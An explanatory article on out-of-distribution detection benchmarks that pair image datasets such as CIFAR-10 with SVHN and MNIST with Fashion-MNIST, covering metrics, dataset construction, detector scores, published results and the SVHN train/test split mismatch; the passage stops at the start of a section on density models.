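# Paired-dataset tests of out-of-distribution detection: CIFAR-10 against SVHN, MNIST against Fashion-MNIST

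## How a test with two datasets works and where it came from

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input differs in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A common test uses two public image collections. Researchers train a network on the first, then mix in pictures from the second and check whether a number computed from the network distinguishes the two. For example, they might train a network to sort the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as ships and frogs, and then test it with cropped pictures of house numbers from SVHN. The house numbers belong to none of the ten classes, so a good detector should flag them.

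Classifiers need such a detector because they have no way of declining to answer. Researchers commonly make what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption: test data come from the same distribution as training data. The standard design of a classifier has this assumption built in. A network for K classes ends in K real numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

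p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Softmax probabilities always sum to one over the classes the network knows. The exponential also turns a small lead in logits into a large lead in probability. With ten classes and nine of the logits at 0, a tenth logit of 2 gets a probability of 45%, a logit of 4 gets 86% and a logit of 6 gets 98%, whatever the picture shows. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class an average probability of 91%. They worried that a medical model might classify hard cases with high confidence when it should pass them to a human.

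### One test from start to finish

A paired-dataset test treats the whole of one dataset as familiar and the whole of another, in the same image format, as novel. The model trains on the familiar dataset, called the in-distribution (ID) set. That dataset's test images, which are held out of training, count as familiar. The second dataset is the novel set, which papers usually call the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. An arrow shows the direction of the test, so CIFAR-10→SVHN means training on CIFAR-10 and flagging SVHN images as novel. SVHN→CIFAR-10 is a different test, with the roles reversed.

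*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the procedure about as plainly as any paper does. For CIFAR-10→SVHN it runs like this. The network learns the ten CIFAR-10 classes from 50,000 labelled photographs and sees nothing else. It then processes the 10,000 photographs that CIFAR-10 reserves for testing and the 26,032 test images of SVHN. For each image the detector yields a novelty score, a single number that is higher the less familiar the image. The simplest such score, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the highest softmax probability with its sign reversed. (Many papers report the number unreversed, as a confidence, and treat the familiar images as the "positive" class.)

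The experimenter now has two sets of scores and measures how far they overlap. This comparison uses only the scores, which rate how familiar each image looks. It ignores the labels of the house numbers and whether the network classified a particular 8 as a frog or a truck.

Papers differ on whether any novel images may be used to prepare the detector before the test. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, held back 1,000 images from each novel dataset, used them to choose two settings of their detector, ODIN, and tested on the rest. They add that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant. Even so, tuning on images from the same novel dataset as the test gives the detector help that a system in use can hardly count on. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution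 Detection*, describe a successor, Generalized ODIN, that does not need novel images for tuning.

### Measuring the overlap

The usual summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel images flagged against the share of familiar images flagged as the threshold on the novelty score varies. The area under it is the probability that a random novel image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, with ties counting half.

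Suppose three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two novel ones score 0.3 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a familiar image with a novel one. The novel image at 0.5 scores higher than all three familiar ones, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. CIFAR-10→SVHN involves about 260 million pairs, but the calculation is the same. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the novel images tend to look more familiar than the familiar ones. Only the order of the scores counts, so a network can be far too confident about everything and still reach a high AUROC.

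FPR95 is the percentage of novel images accepted when a single threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar images. Lower is better. With only three familiar images, accepting 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.4. The novel image at 0.3 is then accepted and the one at 0.5 is rejected, so the FPR95 is 50%. The chance level is 95%, because with random scores, novel images are accepted at the same rate as familiar ones.

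The same detector can score well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. Liang and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and used Gaussian noise as the novel set. The softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 84.3%, but its FPR95 was 99.2%, which is worse than chance. The network was less confident on most noise images than on most photographs, but it was more confident on nearly all of the noise images than on the 5% of photographs about which it was least sure. Keeping 95% of the photographs would therefore have meant accepting almost all the noise. Anyone choosing a detector for actual use would want to know its FPR95.

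Average precision, which papers list as AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, and recall is the share of novel images that the detector flags. Ranked from most to least novel, the five toy images run novel, familiar, novel, familiar, familiar. Precision is 1 at the first novel image and 2/3 at the second, so the average is 0.83, which equals the AUROC only by coincidence. If the familiar images are the ones to find and the ranking is reversed, the same five scores give 0.92.

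The chance level of average precision is the share of positives in the test set, which is 0.4 for the first calculation and 0.6 for the second. A score therefore means little without its chance level. With novel images as positives and both test sets used whole, chance is 72% for CIFAR-10→SVHN and 28% for SVHN→CIFAR-10, because SVHN has more test images. Hendrycks and Gimpel print the chance level beside every result for this reason. When they pooled all their novel images against CIFAR-10, the baseline scored 98% with the novel images as positives and 88% with the familiar ones. Chance was 76% and 24% respectively, so the 88% score was further above chance.

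### The datasets

Most of the pairs discussed below come from six datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* documents the two CIFAR collections. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced SVHN, the Street View House Numbers. Yaroslav Bulatov, blogging as yaroslavvb, released notMNIST the same year. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) introduced the dataset of that name. MNIST is the oldest of the six. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits it to Burges, Cortes and LeCun, who built it from data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

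| Dataset | Contents | Image size | Colour | Number of images | How collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits 0–9 | 28×28 | Greyscale | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | Digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, rescaled and centred |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion products in 10 categories | 28×28 | Greyscale | 60,000 training, 10,000 test | Product pictures from the retailer Zalando |
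| notMNIST | Letters A–J | 28×28 | Greyscale | About 19,000 hand-cleaned, 500,000 uncleaned | Letter shapes taken from public fonts |
| SVHN | Digits 0–9 on house-number signs | 32×32 | Colour | 73,257 training, 26,032 test, 531,131 extra | Automatic detector run on Street View images; paid online workers located and transcribed the digits |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of 6 kinds of animal and 4 kinds of vehicle | 32×32 | Colour | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Labelled part of the 80 million tiny images collection |
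| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes, in 20 groups of 5 | 32×32 | Colour | 50,000 training, 10,000 test | Labelled part of the same collection |

NIST's original digits had only black and white pixels. *Automated Sizing and Training of Efficient Deep Autoencoders using Second Order Algorithms* (2023) describes how the makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a 20×20-pixel box, which produced grey edges as a by-product, and then centred it in a 28×28 frame. Nearly half of every MNIST image therefore lies outside the box that held the digit.

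Netzer and colleagues made the SVHN images by widening the box around each digit to a square and resizing the result to 32×32, which they describe as an "MNIST-like format". The digits in the original pictures were 9 to 403 pixels tall, with a median of 28, so the resizing enlarged some crops several times over and shrank others a great deal. Enlarging a nine-pixel digit adds no detail, so the image comes out smooth. The squares can also include more than one digit, and Recalcati and colleagues, who use SVHN as a novel set, give this as their reason for putting all its images in a single class, "number".

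notMNIST is the least formal of the six. By Bulatov's own count about 0.5% of the labels in the cleaned part are wrong and about 6.5% in the uncleaned part, which does no harm when the letters serve only as novel images. His post fixes no official test split. In the comments he recommends training on the uncleaned letters and evaluating on the clean ones, and that leaves papers some room to differ over which letters they use.

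### Why researchers pair them

The datasets in the table fall into two groups: three greyscale sets of 28×28 pixels and three colour sets of 32×32. Tests usually pair datasets from the same group. A network that takes 784 grey values as input cannot accept a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 values, unless the photograph is first resized and converted to greyscale. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this to make one of their novel sets for MNIST, but the detector may then be responding to the conversion. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell note that the two datasets in each of their pairs have the same image size.

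Using datasets with the same format matters even more for density models, which are generative models that assign each image a likelihood. In principle, that likelihood could directly measure how familiar an image is. But a density over 784 values and a density over 3,072 values have different units, so comparing them is meaningless. Later work could meaningfully report that models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images because the two datasets share a format.

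The two datasets must not share classes. SVHN and MNIST would make a poor pair because both contain the digits 0 to 9, and an MNIST classifier that reads a house number correctly has made no mistake to flag. CIFAR-10 has no digit classes, so every SVHN image is novel to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and nobody has to label the images individually. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more alike, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) describes their classes as similar but disjoint.

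The other main reason for using these pairs is convenience. Xiao and colleagues designed Fashion-MNIST as a "direct drop-in replacement" for MNIST and point out that a user need only change the web address from which the program fetches its data. They intended it for classification, but it is just as easy to use as the novel set for MNIST. Real anomalies are harder to collect. Abnormal events barely occur, as Salehi and colleagues remark, so someone has to wait for them or stage them. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes in its benchmarks MVTec-AD, a collection of images of industrial products with and without defects. MVTec-AD has 1,725 test images across 15 categories. SVHN has fifteen times as many, and researchers need only download them.

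Using a second dataset also leaves the first one intact, so the test works with any network already trained on CIFAR-10. The main alternative, the held-out-class test, removes some classes from training and uses them as the novel set. Each split then requires training a new network on a reduced CIFAR-10 that nobody uses for anything else.

Recalcati and colleagues conclude that researchers choose datasets that are easy to collect and process and that let them compare results with earlier papers. Those are respectable reasons for choosing a test, but they don't concern the unfamiliar inputs that a deployed classifier is likely to receive.

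### Two kinds of difference at once

A new image can differ from the training images by a semantic shift, which is a change in what the image shows, such as a class absent from training. It can also differ by a covariate shift, in which the class stays the same but the appearance changes, for example because of a different camera, different cropping or heavier compression.

MNIST provides examples of both covariate and semantic shift. The digits in NIST's original training and test data came from two different populations of writers, which is a covariate shift because the handwriting differed but the digit classes did not. The makers of MNIST deliberately removed this shift. *Cold Case* (2019), which reconstructs how they worked, quotes their account of splitting NIST's test set, written by 500 people, and moving the first 250 writers' characters into the new training set. Yang and colleagues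 include a held-out-class test with an almost purely semantic shift, in which a network learns six of the ten digits and has to flag the other four. The writers, scanners and rescaling are the same for all ten digits.

Two whole datasets differ in both their classes and their appearance. The experimenter chose them to have different classes. They look different because separate people made them by separate means, and each way of finding, cropping and resizing pictures leaves traces in the pixels. Two collections made by the same people with the same equipment, differing only in their classes, would amount to one dataset cut in two, which is the held-out-class test. Even that test does not completely separate class from appearance, because what an image shows affects its brightness and edges; for example, a 1 needs less ink than an 8.

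In CIFAR-10→SVHN, every familiar image comes from one source and every novel image from the other, so any property that separates the sources will also separate familiar from novel. A detector might respond to the absence of animals and vehicles, or to low-level statistics such as brightness, contrast, smoothness or compressed size, which can be measured without recognising any object. Either can produce the same AUROC, so a reader cannot tell from the AUROC alone which one the detector responded to.

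Yang and colleagues report the complaint that a detector could do well on early benchmarks by picking up superficial differences between datasets. They respond by sorting novel datasets into near and far. Near sets have classes that resemble the training classes and bring only a semantic shift, while far sets have plainly different classes and add an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10 they count CIFAR-100 as near and MNIST as far, which seems fair. For MNIST they count both notMNIST and Fashion-MNIST as near because the background style is similar, which is harder to accept. All three have black backgrounds, but a shirt is a solid grey area where a digit is a thin stroke, and letters from a font file are more even than handwriting, so a detector could tell either set from MNIST without recognizing digits.

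### Where the tests came from

Salehi and colleagues trace statisticians' interest in outliers to 1969. The present form of the test goes back to two papers that appeared within about two months of each other at the end of 2016. Recalcati and colleagues credit the earlier paper, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, with introducing the concept of out-of-distribution detection and its first benchmark and metrics.

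Hendrycks and Gimpel set out to define standard tasks for out-of-distribution detection. They paired CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with novel images from SUN, a database of scenes in 397 categories, and with synthetic noise. They paired MNIST with notMNIST, handwritten characters from Omniglot, black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of noise. Their image sets did not include SVHN, and Fashion-MNIST did not yet exist.

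Their MNIST results show an odd pattern that recurred in later work. The softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 99% against uniform noise, 96% against Omniglot, 95% against the grey photographs, 90% against Gaussian noise and only 85% against notMNIST. Omniglot's handwritten characters from other alphabets look more like handwritten digits than notMNIST's printed letters do, at least to a person, yet the network was better at separating the Omniglot characters from the digits. It also gave the notMNIST letters an average top probability of 92%, higher than the 86% it gave to the digits it misclassified. The AUROC was still well above chance because most digits scored even higher.

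For Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, then at DeepMind, the level of confidence was the very thing to examine. They were testing deep ensembles, groups of networks that start from different random weights and average their predictions, and they wanted to know whether such a group "knows what it knows". They trained a small network on MNIST and ran it on the MNIST test digits and on notMNIST letters. As their measure they took the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

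H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K),

which is 0 when one class gets all the probability and, for ten classes, reaches its maximum of about 2.3 (in natural logarithms) when all get the same. On digits the entropy should be low. On letters they expected the predictions to move towards uniform, though they conceded that nobody knows the true probabilities in that case.

They judged the outcome from histograms, without an AUROC. As the ensemble grew, its entropy on the letters rose much faster than that of MC-dropout, a rival method that makes repeated predictions with one network while randomly switching off some of its units. MC-dropout gave a cluster of letters an entropy near zero, meaning it was almost certain they were digits. When the experimenters mixed digits and letters and kept only the predictions above a given confidence, MC-dropout's accuracy stayed low even when that threshold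 was high. The members of the ensemble agreed with each other most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Since a plain vertical stroke is a fair example of either, it was arguably correct in at least that case to read the letter as a digit, although the test assumes otherwise.

The same paper ran SVHN→CIFAR-10, with a similar outcome, and then a test on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with dogs as the known classes and everything else as unknown. The colour pair was therefore first used with SVHN as the training set. The direction soon reversed. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* trained on each of the two in turn, and *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reused MNIST→notMNIST but ran the colour pair as CIFAR-10→SVHN. In plots of error against confidence, the methods it compared differed clearly on MNIST→notMNIST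 but not on CIFAR-10→SVHN. Meanwhile, Liang and colleagues had kept the CIFAR training sets of Hendrycks and Gimpel and added other novel sets, made of cropped and shrunken images from the larger collections TinyImageNet and LSUN.

Recalcati and colleagues counted the datasets used in 63 papers published between 2015 and 2021. CIFAR-10 appears in 87% of them, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in 57% each, MNIST in 56% and Fashion-MNIST in 19%. CIFAR-10 was more often the ID set (55 papers) than a novel set (39), while SVHN was more often a novel set (34) than the ID set (20). LSUN was a novel set in 23 papers and never the ID set.

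The count covers individual datasets, not pairs, but it gives a lower bound on how many papers used both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If 55 of the 63 papers trained on CIFAR-10 and 34 used SVHN as a novel set, at least 26 did both, very probably testing one against the other.

Papers since then have continued to use the old datasets. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests its detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and claims an AUROC of up to 0.999. Yang and colleagues had already complained in 2022 that scores on some benchmarks were saturated above 99%, where a gain from 99.2% to 99.4% is no longer very meaningful.

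## CIFAR-10 against SVHN with image classifiers

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has ten classes, all animals or vehicles, so it has to assign every SVHN house number to one of them. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports an example in which such a classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a top softmax probability of 1.0 and an SVHN crop 0.99, so anyone looking only at the probabilities would trust both answers.

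Other novelty scores computed from the same network separate the two images better. Researchers have tried four main kinds on this dataset pair, and each can give a house-number crop a high value for a different reason.

### Softmax probability

The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, −max_k p_k, gives the two images scores of −1.0 and −0.99. The house number ranks as only slightly more novel, and a CIFAR-10 photograph with a top probability of 98% would rank as more novel than the house number.

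A crop gets a high score here when its highest logits are close together. A curved 6 in front of brickwork, for example, might raise the logits for both bird and frog. If one logit is clearly the largest, the score is low, even if that logit is small. This is because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all ten leaves every probability unchanged.

### Energy and temperature

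The energy score keeps the general level. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) writes it as

E(x) = −T log( exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T) )

where T, the temperature, is a constant that the experimenter chooses. Higher energy means less familiar. The photograph in the example has an energy of −11.19 and the house number −7.11, a much clearer difference than 1.0 against 0.99.

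The logits explain the discrepancy. At T = 1, the definitions of softmax and energy give

log(max_k p_k) = z_max + E

so the leading logit must have been about 11.2 for the photograph and 7.1 for the house number. The house number produced a far weaker response, but the nine competing logits were so low (around 0.3 each would fit the figures) that the softmax function turned it into near-certainty anyway. In the softmax score the leading logit and the energy cancel almost exactly, and the gap of four units disappears.

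ODIN, the detector of Liang and colleagues, recovers some of the gap by dividing the logits by a temperature before applying the softmax function. If the nine other logits are 0.3 for both images, a temperature of 10 gives the photograph a top probability of 25% and the house number 18%. For a very high temperature the top probability is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T)

which ranks images by how far the leading logit stands above the average logit. The differences in probability become tiny, but AUROC depends only on the ranking.

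ODIN also alters the image before scoring it, moving every pixel value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability. This tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for novel ones. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method searched 21 values of ε for each novel dataset.

A house-number crop has higher energy when the network responds weakly to every class, and low contrast alone can cause that. In an idealised network with the usual layers but no constant terms, halving the contrast of the input, with pixel values measured from mid-grey, halves every logit. The familiar photograph's leading logit then falls from 11.2 to 5.6 and its energy rises to about −5.6, so a faded copy of the photograph counts as more novel than the house number. Real networks have constant terms, which make the effect less exact. Still, many SVHN crops are enlargements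 of small, blurred signs, and a detector that flags them for their weak response may only be detecting the blur.

### Distance in feature space

Just before the logits, a classifier represents each image as a long list of numbers, its features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far these lie from those of the training images. It computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around the class means. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

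M(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary less. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5. A deviation of 5 units from the class mean adds 1 to the score if it is in the first feature and 100 if it is in the second.

The method assumes that the features of each class roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. Salehi and colleagues report some support for this, since using this distance to assign images to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax output, or more accurate.

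A house number can therefore get a high score by departing from CIFAR-10 in any respect in which CIFAR-10 images hardly differ from each other. That respect may have nothing to do with animals or vehicles. The full method makes this likelier, because it computes the distance at several layers and adds the results with weights from a logistic regression. Early layers of image classifiers respond mostly to edges and colours, so a crop with two flat colours and a few smooth edges could end up far from every class mean there. (As in ODIN, the method also shifts the pixels slightly before scoring, here in the direction that reduces the distance.)

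### Training with auxiliary outliers

All the scores so far work on a finished classifier. Outlier Exposure, the method of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), changes the training. Alongside the labelled photographs the network receives images from an auxiliary dataset that shares no images with the novel set, and it minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + λ · L_OE(f(x′))

L is the ordinary classification loss on a familiar image x with label y, x′ is an auxiliary image, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. For a classifier, the usual extra term penalises any departure from equal probabilities:

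L_OE = −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))

With ten classes, the penalty is lowest, at 2.3, when all the probabilities are equal. A prediction like the one for the house number, with 0.99 for one class and the remaining 0.01 spread over the other nine, has a penalty of 6.1. After training, the experimenter can use the softmax score again.

The network is meant to apply what it learns from the auxiliary images to novel images of other kinds. A house number gets a high score if the network responds to it as it does to the auxiliary images. The network might respond this way because the crop shows no animal or vehicle. But it could also reduce the penalty by learning to tell the auxiliary images from CIFAR-10 by their source, since the two sets were resized and compressed differently.

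### Ten years of scores on one test

The two 2016 papers that started this kind of testing reported no AUROC for the pair, so the best comparison comes from reruns of the old methods. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 40 methods under a single protocol. For CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, for 100 epochs and repeated the training three times. They chose each method's settings with 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 images from 20 categories of Tiny ImageNet, so they tuned no method on SVHN.

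The first version of OpenOOD did not use SVHN with CIFAR-10. Version 1.5 puts SVHN in the far group, with MNIST, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues justify this by saying that such images differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics, and should therefore be easier to detect.

Their paper averages the results within each group. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) report the SVHN results separately in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* and add their own method, FOLD. The older methods' figures in the table below come from OpenOOD v1.5.

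Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as the positives, so FPR95 in the last column is the share of familiar photographs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the house numbers. Lower is better, as it is in papers that treat familiar images as the positives, but the numbers are not comparable with those papers' results.

| Score | Year | Computed from | AUROC | Photographs wrongly flagged |
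|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 2016 | Probabilities | 91.5% | 25.8% |
| ODIN | 2017 | Temperature-scaled probabilities, altered image | 84.6% | 68.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2018 | Features | 91.2% | 26.0% |
| Energy | 2020 | Logits | 91.8% | 35.1% |
| ViM | 2022 | Logits, and the part of the features that training images hardly use | 94.5% | 19.3% |
| KNN | 2022 | Distance to the features of nearby training images | 92.7% | 22.6% |
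| ASH | 2023 | Logits, after deleting most activations in a late layer | 73.5% | 83.6% |
| FOLD | 2026 | How sharply the energy curves as the features change | 91.6% | 28.5% |

These results show little sign of progress. The simplest score, from 2016, reaches 91.5%, and the newest reaches 91.6%. FOLD has the highest average over the six novel sets that Park and colleagues use with CIFAR-10, but on SVHN it scores below ViM and KNN.

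Most of the differences are also too small to interpret. Park and colleagues average three training runs and don't report the spread for individual novel sets. Zhang and colleagues give standard deviations for the average of the four far sets, which are 0.4 percentage points for the softmax baseline, 0.9 for energy and 1.4 for the Mahalanobis distance. The gaps between these three scores on SVHN are at most 0.6 points. ViM's lead of about three points over the baseline is more likely to be real. ASH's failure certainly looks real, and it shows how badly a method can do here even if it works elsewhere, since Zhang and colleagues found ASH extremely strong on ImageNet.

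The energy score's result is odd given the single-image example. Its AUROC is slightly higher than the softmax baseline's, but when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the house numbers, it wrongly flags 35% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the baseline. That threshold depends on the 5% of house numbers that look most familiar, and some of them must have very low energy. Perhaps these are the sharp, high-contrast crops, which would produce large logits for the same reason that faded images produce small ones.

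Two results fit this explanation, though neither isolates SVHN. Park and colleagues divided each image's feature vector by its length before computing seven scores, which removes the overall strength of the response. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the average AUROC over all their novel sets and scores rose from 87.1% to 91.3%. LogitNorm, which trains and tests the classifier with logit vectors normalised to a common length, averaged 96.7% on the far sets in the tests of Zhang and colleagues. So for CIFAR-10, the overall strength of the response, which the energy score was designed to preserve, appears to hurt detection more than it helps. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, however, dividing by the length cut the energy score's AUROC from 87.5% to 64.9%.

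The Mahalanobis distance in the table uses only the last layer before the logits and averages 89.7% on the four far sets. Combining several layers, as the original method did, lowers the average to 73.9%. Early layers may well capture how smooth or colourful a house number is, but the detector had no SVHN images for setting how much weight to give them.

Park and colleagues found that the curvature FOLD builds on is, on average, about eight times as high for SVHN images as for CIFAR-10 test images. Even so, FOLD's AUROC is no better than the softmax baseline's. A few extreme images can greatly raise an average but have little effect on AUROC, which depends on how often an SVHN image ranks above a CIFAR-10 image.

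### Is the test saturated?

Changing the training helps more than changing the score. Outlier Exposure averaged 96.0% on the far sets, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points over three runs. Zhang and colleagues took its auxiliary images from 597 ImageNet classes, chosen to avoid overlap with CIFAR and the novel sets. They mention that the first version of the benchmark allowed such overlap, which in effect turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Outlier Exposure did no better on the far sets than LogitNorm, which uses no extra images.

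Some detectors reportedly separate the two datasets almost perfectly. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the source of the 0.999 mentioned earlier, lists two previous methods, SSD and MAPLE, at 0.996 on CIFAR-10→SVHN. Its own method trains a ResNet-50 without labels to group altered versions of the same photograph together. It then connects each training photograph to its seven nearest neighbours in feature space, splits the resulting graph into clusters and scores a new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The graph had 13 clusters. The experimenters chose seven neighbours partly because this gave a number of clusters close to CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the class structure had some influence on a method described as unsupervised.

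The test is saturated for detectors of this kind but far from saturated for scores computed from an ordinary ResNet-18, which range from 73.5% to 94.5% in the table. The two groups differ in network, training and score, so the gap between them does not have a single cause. CSI, another method that learns from altered versions of photographs, averaged only 92.0% on the four far sets in OpenOOD v1.5, so this style of training does not guarantee a near-perfect result.

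A useful control for the look of the crops would be to score every image without a network, using a single pixel statistic such as the average difference between neighbouring pixels, and compute the AUROC. None of the methods in OpenOOD v1.5 is this simple. If the statistic reached 90% on CIFAR-10→SVHN, the softmax baseline's 91.5% would be no evidence that the network recognised anything. A result near 50% would rule out that statistic as the explanation, though a combination of several might still explain the baseline's score.

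### Swapping the roles

For SVHN→CIFAR-10, a new network is trained on digits and has to detect photographs of animals and vehicles. This should usually be the easier direction, mainly because a classifier is likely to be unsure about fewer of the familiar images. AUROC measures how often novel images rank above familiar ones, so a classifier that is unsure about many familiar images can score poorly even if it is also unsure about the novel ones.

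CIFAR-100→SVHN gives an idea of how much this matters. It uses the same house numbers as CIFAR-10→SVHN for its novel images, and again a ResNet-18, but the classifier labels only 77% of the familiar test images correctly, compared with 95% for CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues found that the softmax baseline's AUROC falls from 91.5% to 78.4%, and the share of photographs wrongly flagged rises from 26% to 59%. The Mahalanobis distance's AUROC drops even further, from 91.2% to 70.7%. The same novel images can clearly be much harder to detect when the familiar ones are harder to classify, although accuracy is not the only difference, since 100 classes also leave more room for the probabilities to spread.

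With SVHN as the ID set, the difference should help the detector. The classifier has only ten shapes to learn and plenty of training images. At 32×32 pixels, two digits seldom look as alike as a cat and a dog do. A good digit classifier can therefore be confident about nearly all SVHN test images, so moderate uncertainty about a CIFAR-10 image is enough to rank it as more likely to be OOD. Most CIFAR-10 images also lack a clear central stroke that would strongly favour one digit.

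However, a network that only has to distinguish digits can ignore most features of a photograph, including its colours and textures. It might then mistake a ship's mast for a 1, much as the MNIST ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did with the letter I. OpenOOD v1.5 does not test which effect is stronger, since SVHN is not among its four training sets.

### SVHN's training and test images differ

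A paired-dataset test treats the in-distribution dataset's held-out test images as examples of familiar data. This makes sense only if they come from the same distribution as the training images. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that SVHN's training and test images come from different distributions.

They compared sets of images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which researchers normally use to judge how closely generated images resemble real ones. It passes both sets through a network trained on ImageNet, takes the features just before the output, and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set:

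FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower FID means more similar sets. Xiao and his co-authors drew two separate random samples of 10,000 images from SVHN's training set and one of 10,000 from its test set. If the official split were random, the two training samples should be about as far from each other as either is from the test sample. The researchers repeated the draw five times and ran the same check on CIFAR-10.

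| Dataset | FID, training sample to training sample | FID, training sample to test sample |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, official split | 3.31 ± 0.03 | 16.69 ± 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.20 ± 0.04 | 5.21 ± 0.03 |
| SVHN-Remix | 3.33 ± 0.02 | 3.33 ± 0.02 |

The two distances are practically the same for CIFAR-10, but for SVHN the second is five times the first, a difference far too large to come from sampling chance.

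Nobody had noticed the mismatch in twelve years of digit recognition because it hardly affects classifiers. When the three researchers trained one ResNet-18 on the official split and another on a reshuffled one, the test losses were similar. They infer that the test images all lie within the range of the training images but include a larger share of easy ones. If the test set had contained kinds of house number missing from training, the classifier would have made more mistakes on it. The Inception Score, another common measure, also did not reveal the mismatch, because it evaluates one set of images at a time, based on how clearly a classifier can label them and how varied the labels are.

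The effect on a classifier-based detector for SVHN→CIFAR-10 is therefore probably small. If anything, a surplus of easy digits among the SVHN test images would make them look a little more familiar to the detector and raise the AUROC.

Density models are much more sensitive than classifiers to the difference between SVHN's training and test images, because likelihood depends on how common an image's characteristics are in the training data, not only on whether the digit is legible. Xiao and his co-authors trained a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder with residual layers on SVHN and measured bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood per pixel value, where lower is better. A model normally does slightly better on its training images than on unseen ones, but both of these did much better on the test images. A simpler autoencoder also did better on the test images at first, and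 did better on the training images only once it began to overfit. Someone comparing models by their test likelihood on SVHN could easily mistake the ease of the test images for good generalisation.

Their remedy, SVHN-Remix, pools the official training and test images, shuffles them and splits them again into training and test sets, each with its original number of images per digit. As the table shows, the two distances then agree. With the new split, the diffusion model and the residual autoencoder also return to the normal pattern, doing slightly better on training than on test images.

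The mismatch also matters when researchers train a density model on CIFAR-10 and use the official SVHN test images as the novel set. Those images are the easier part of SVHN, and models trained on house numbers already assign them unusually high likelihoods.

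## CIFAR-10 against SVHN with density models

A density model learns from the CIFAR-10 photographs alone, without their class labels. The idea of using its likelihoods to protect a classifier goes back at least to Christopher Bishop in 1994: check the likelihood of the input first, and make no prediction if it is too low. The novelty score here is the number of bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

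D is the number of pixel values, here 3,072. The result is roughly the compressed size of the image, in bits per pixel value. A raw image uses 8 bits per pixel value, so if a model gives it 3 bits per dimension, a code built from that model could store it in about three-eighths of the space.

### House numbers come out likelier than photographs

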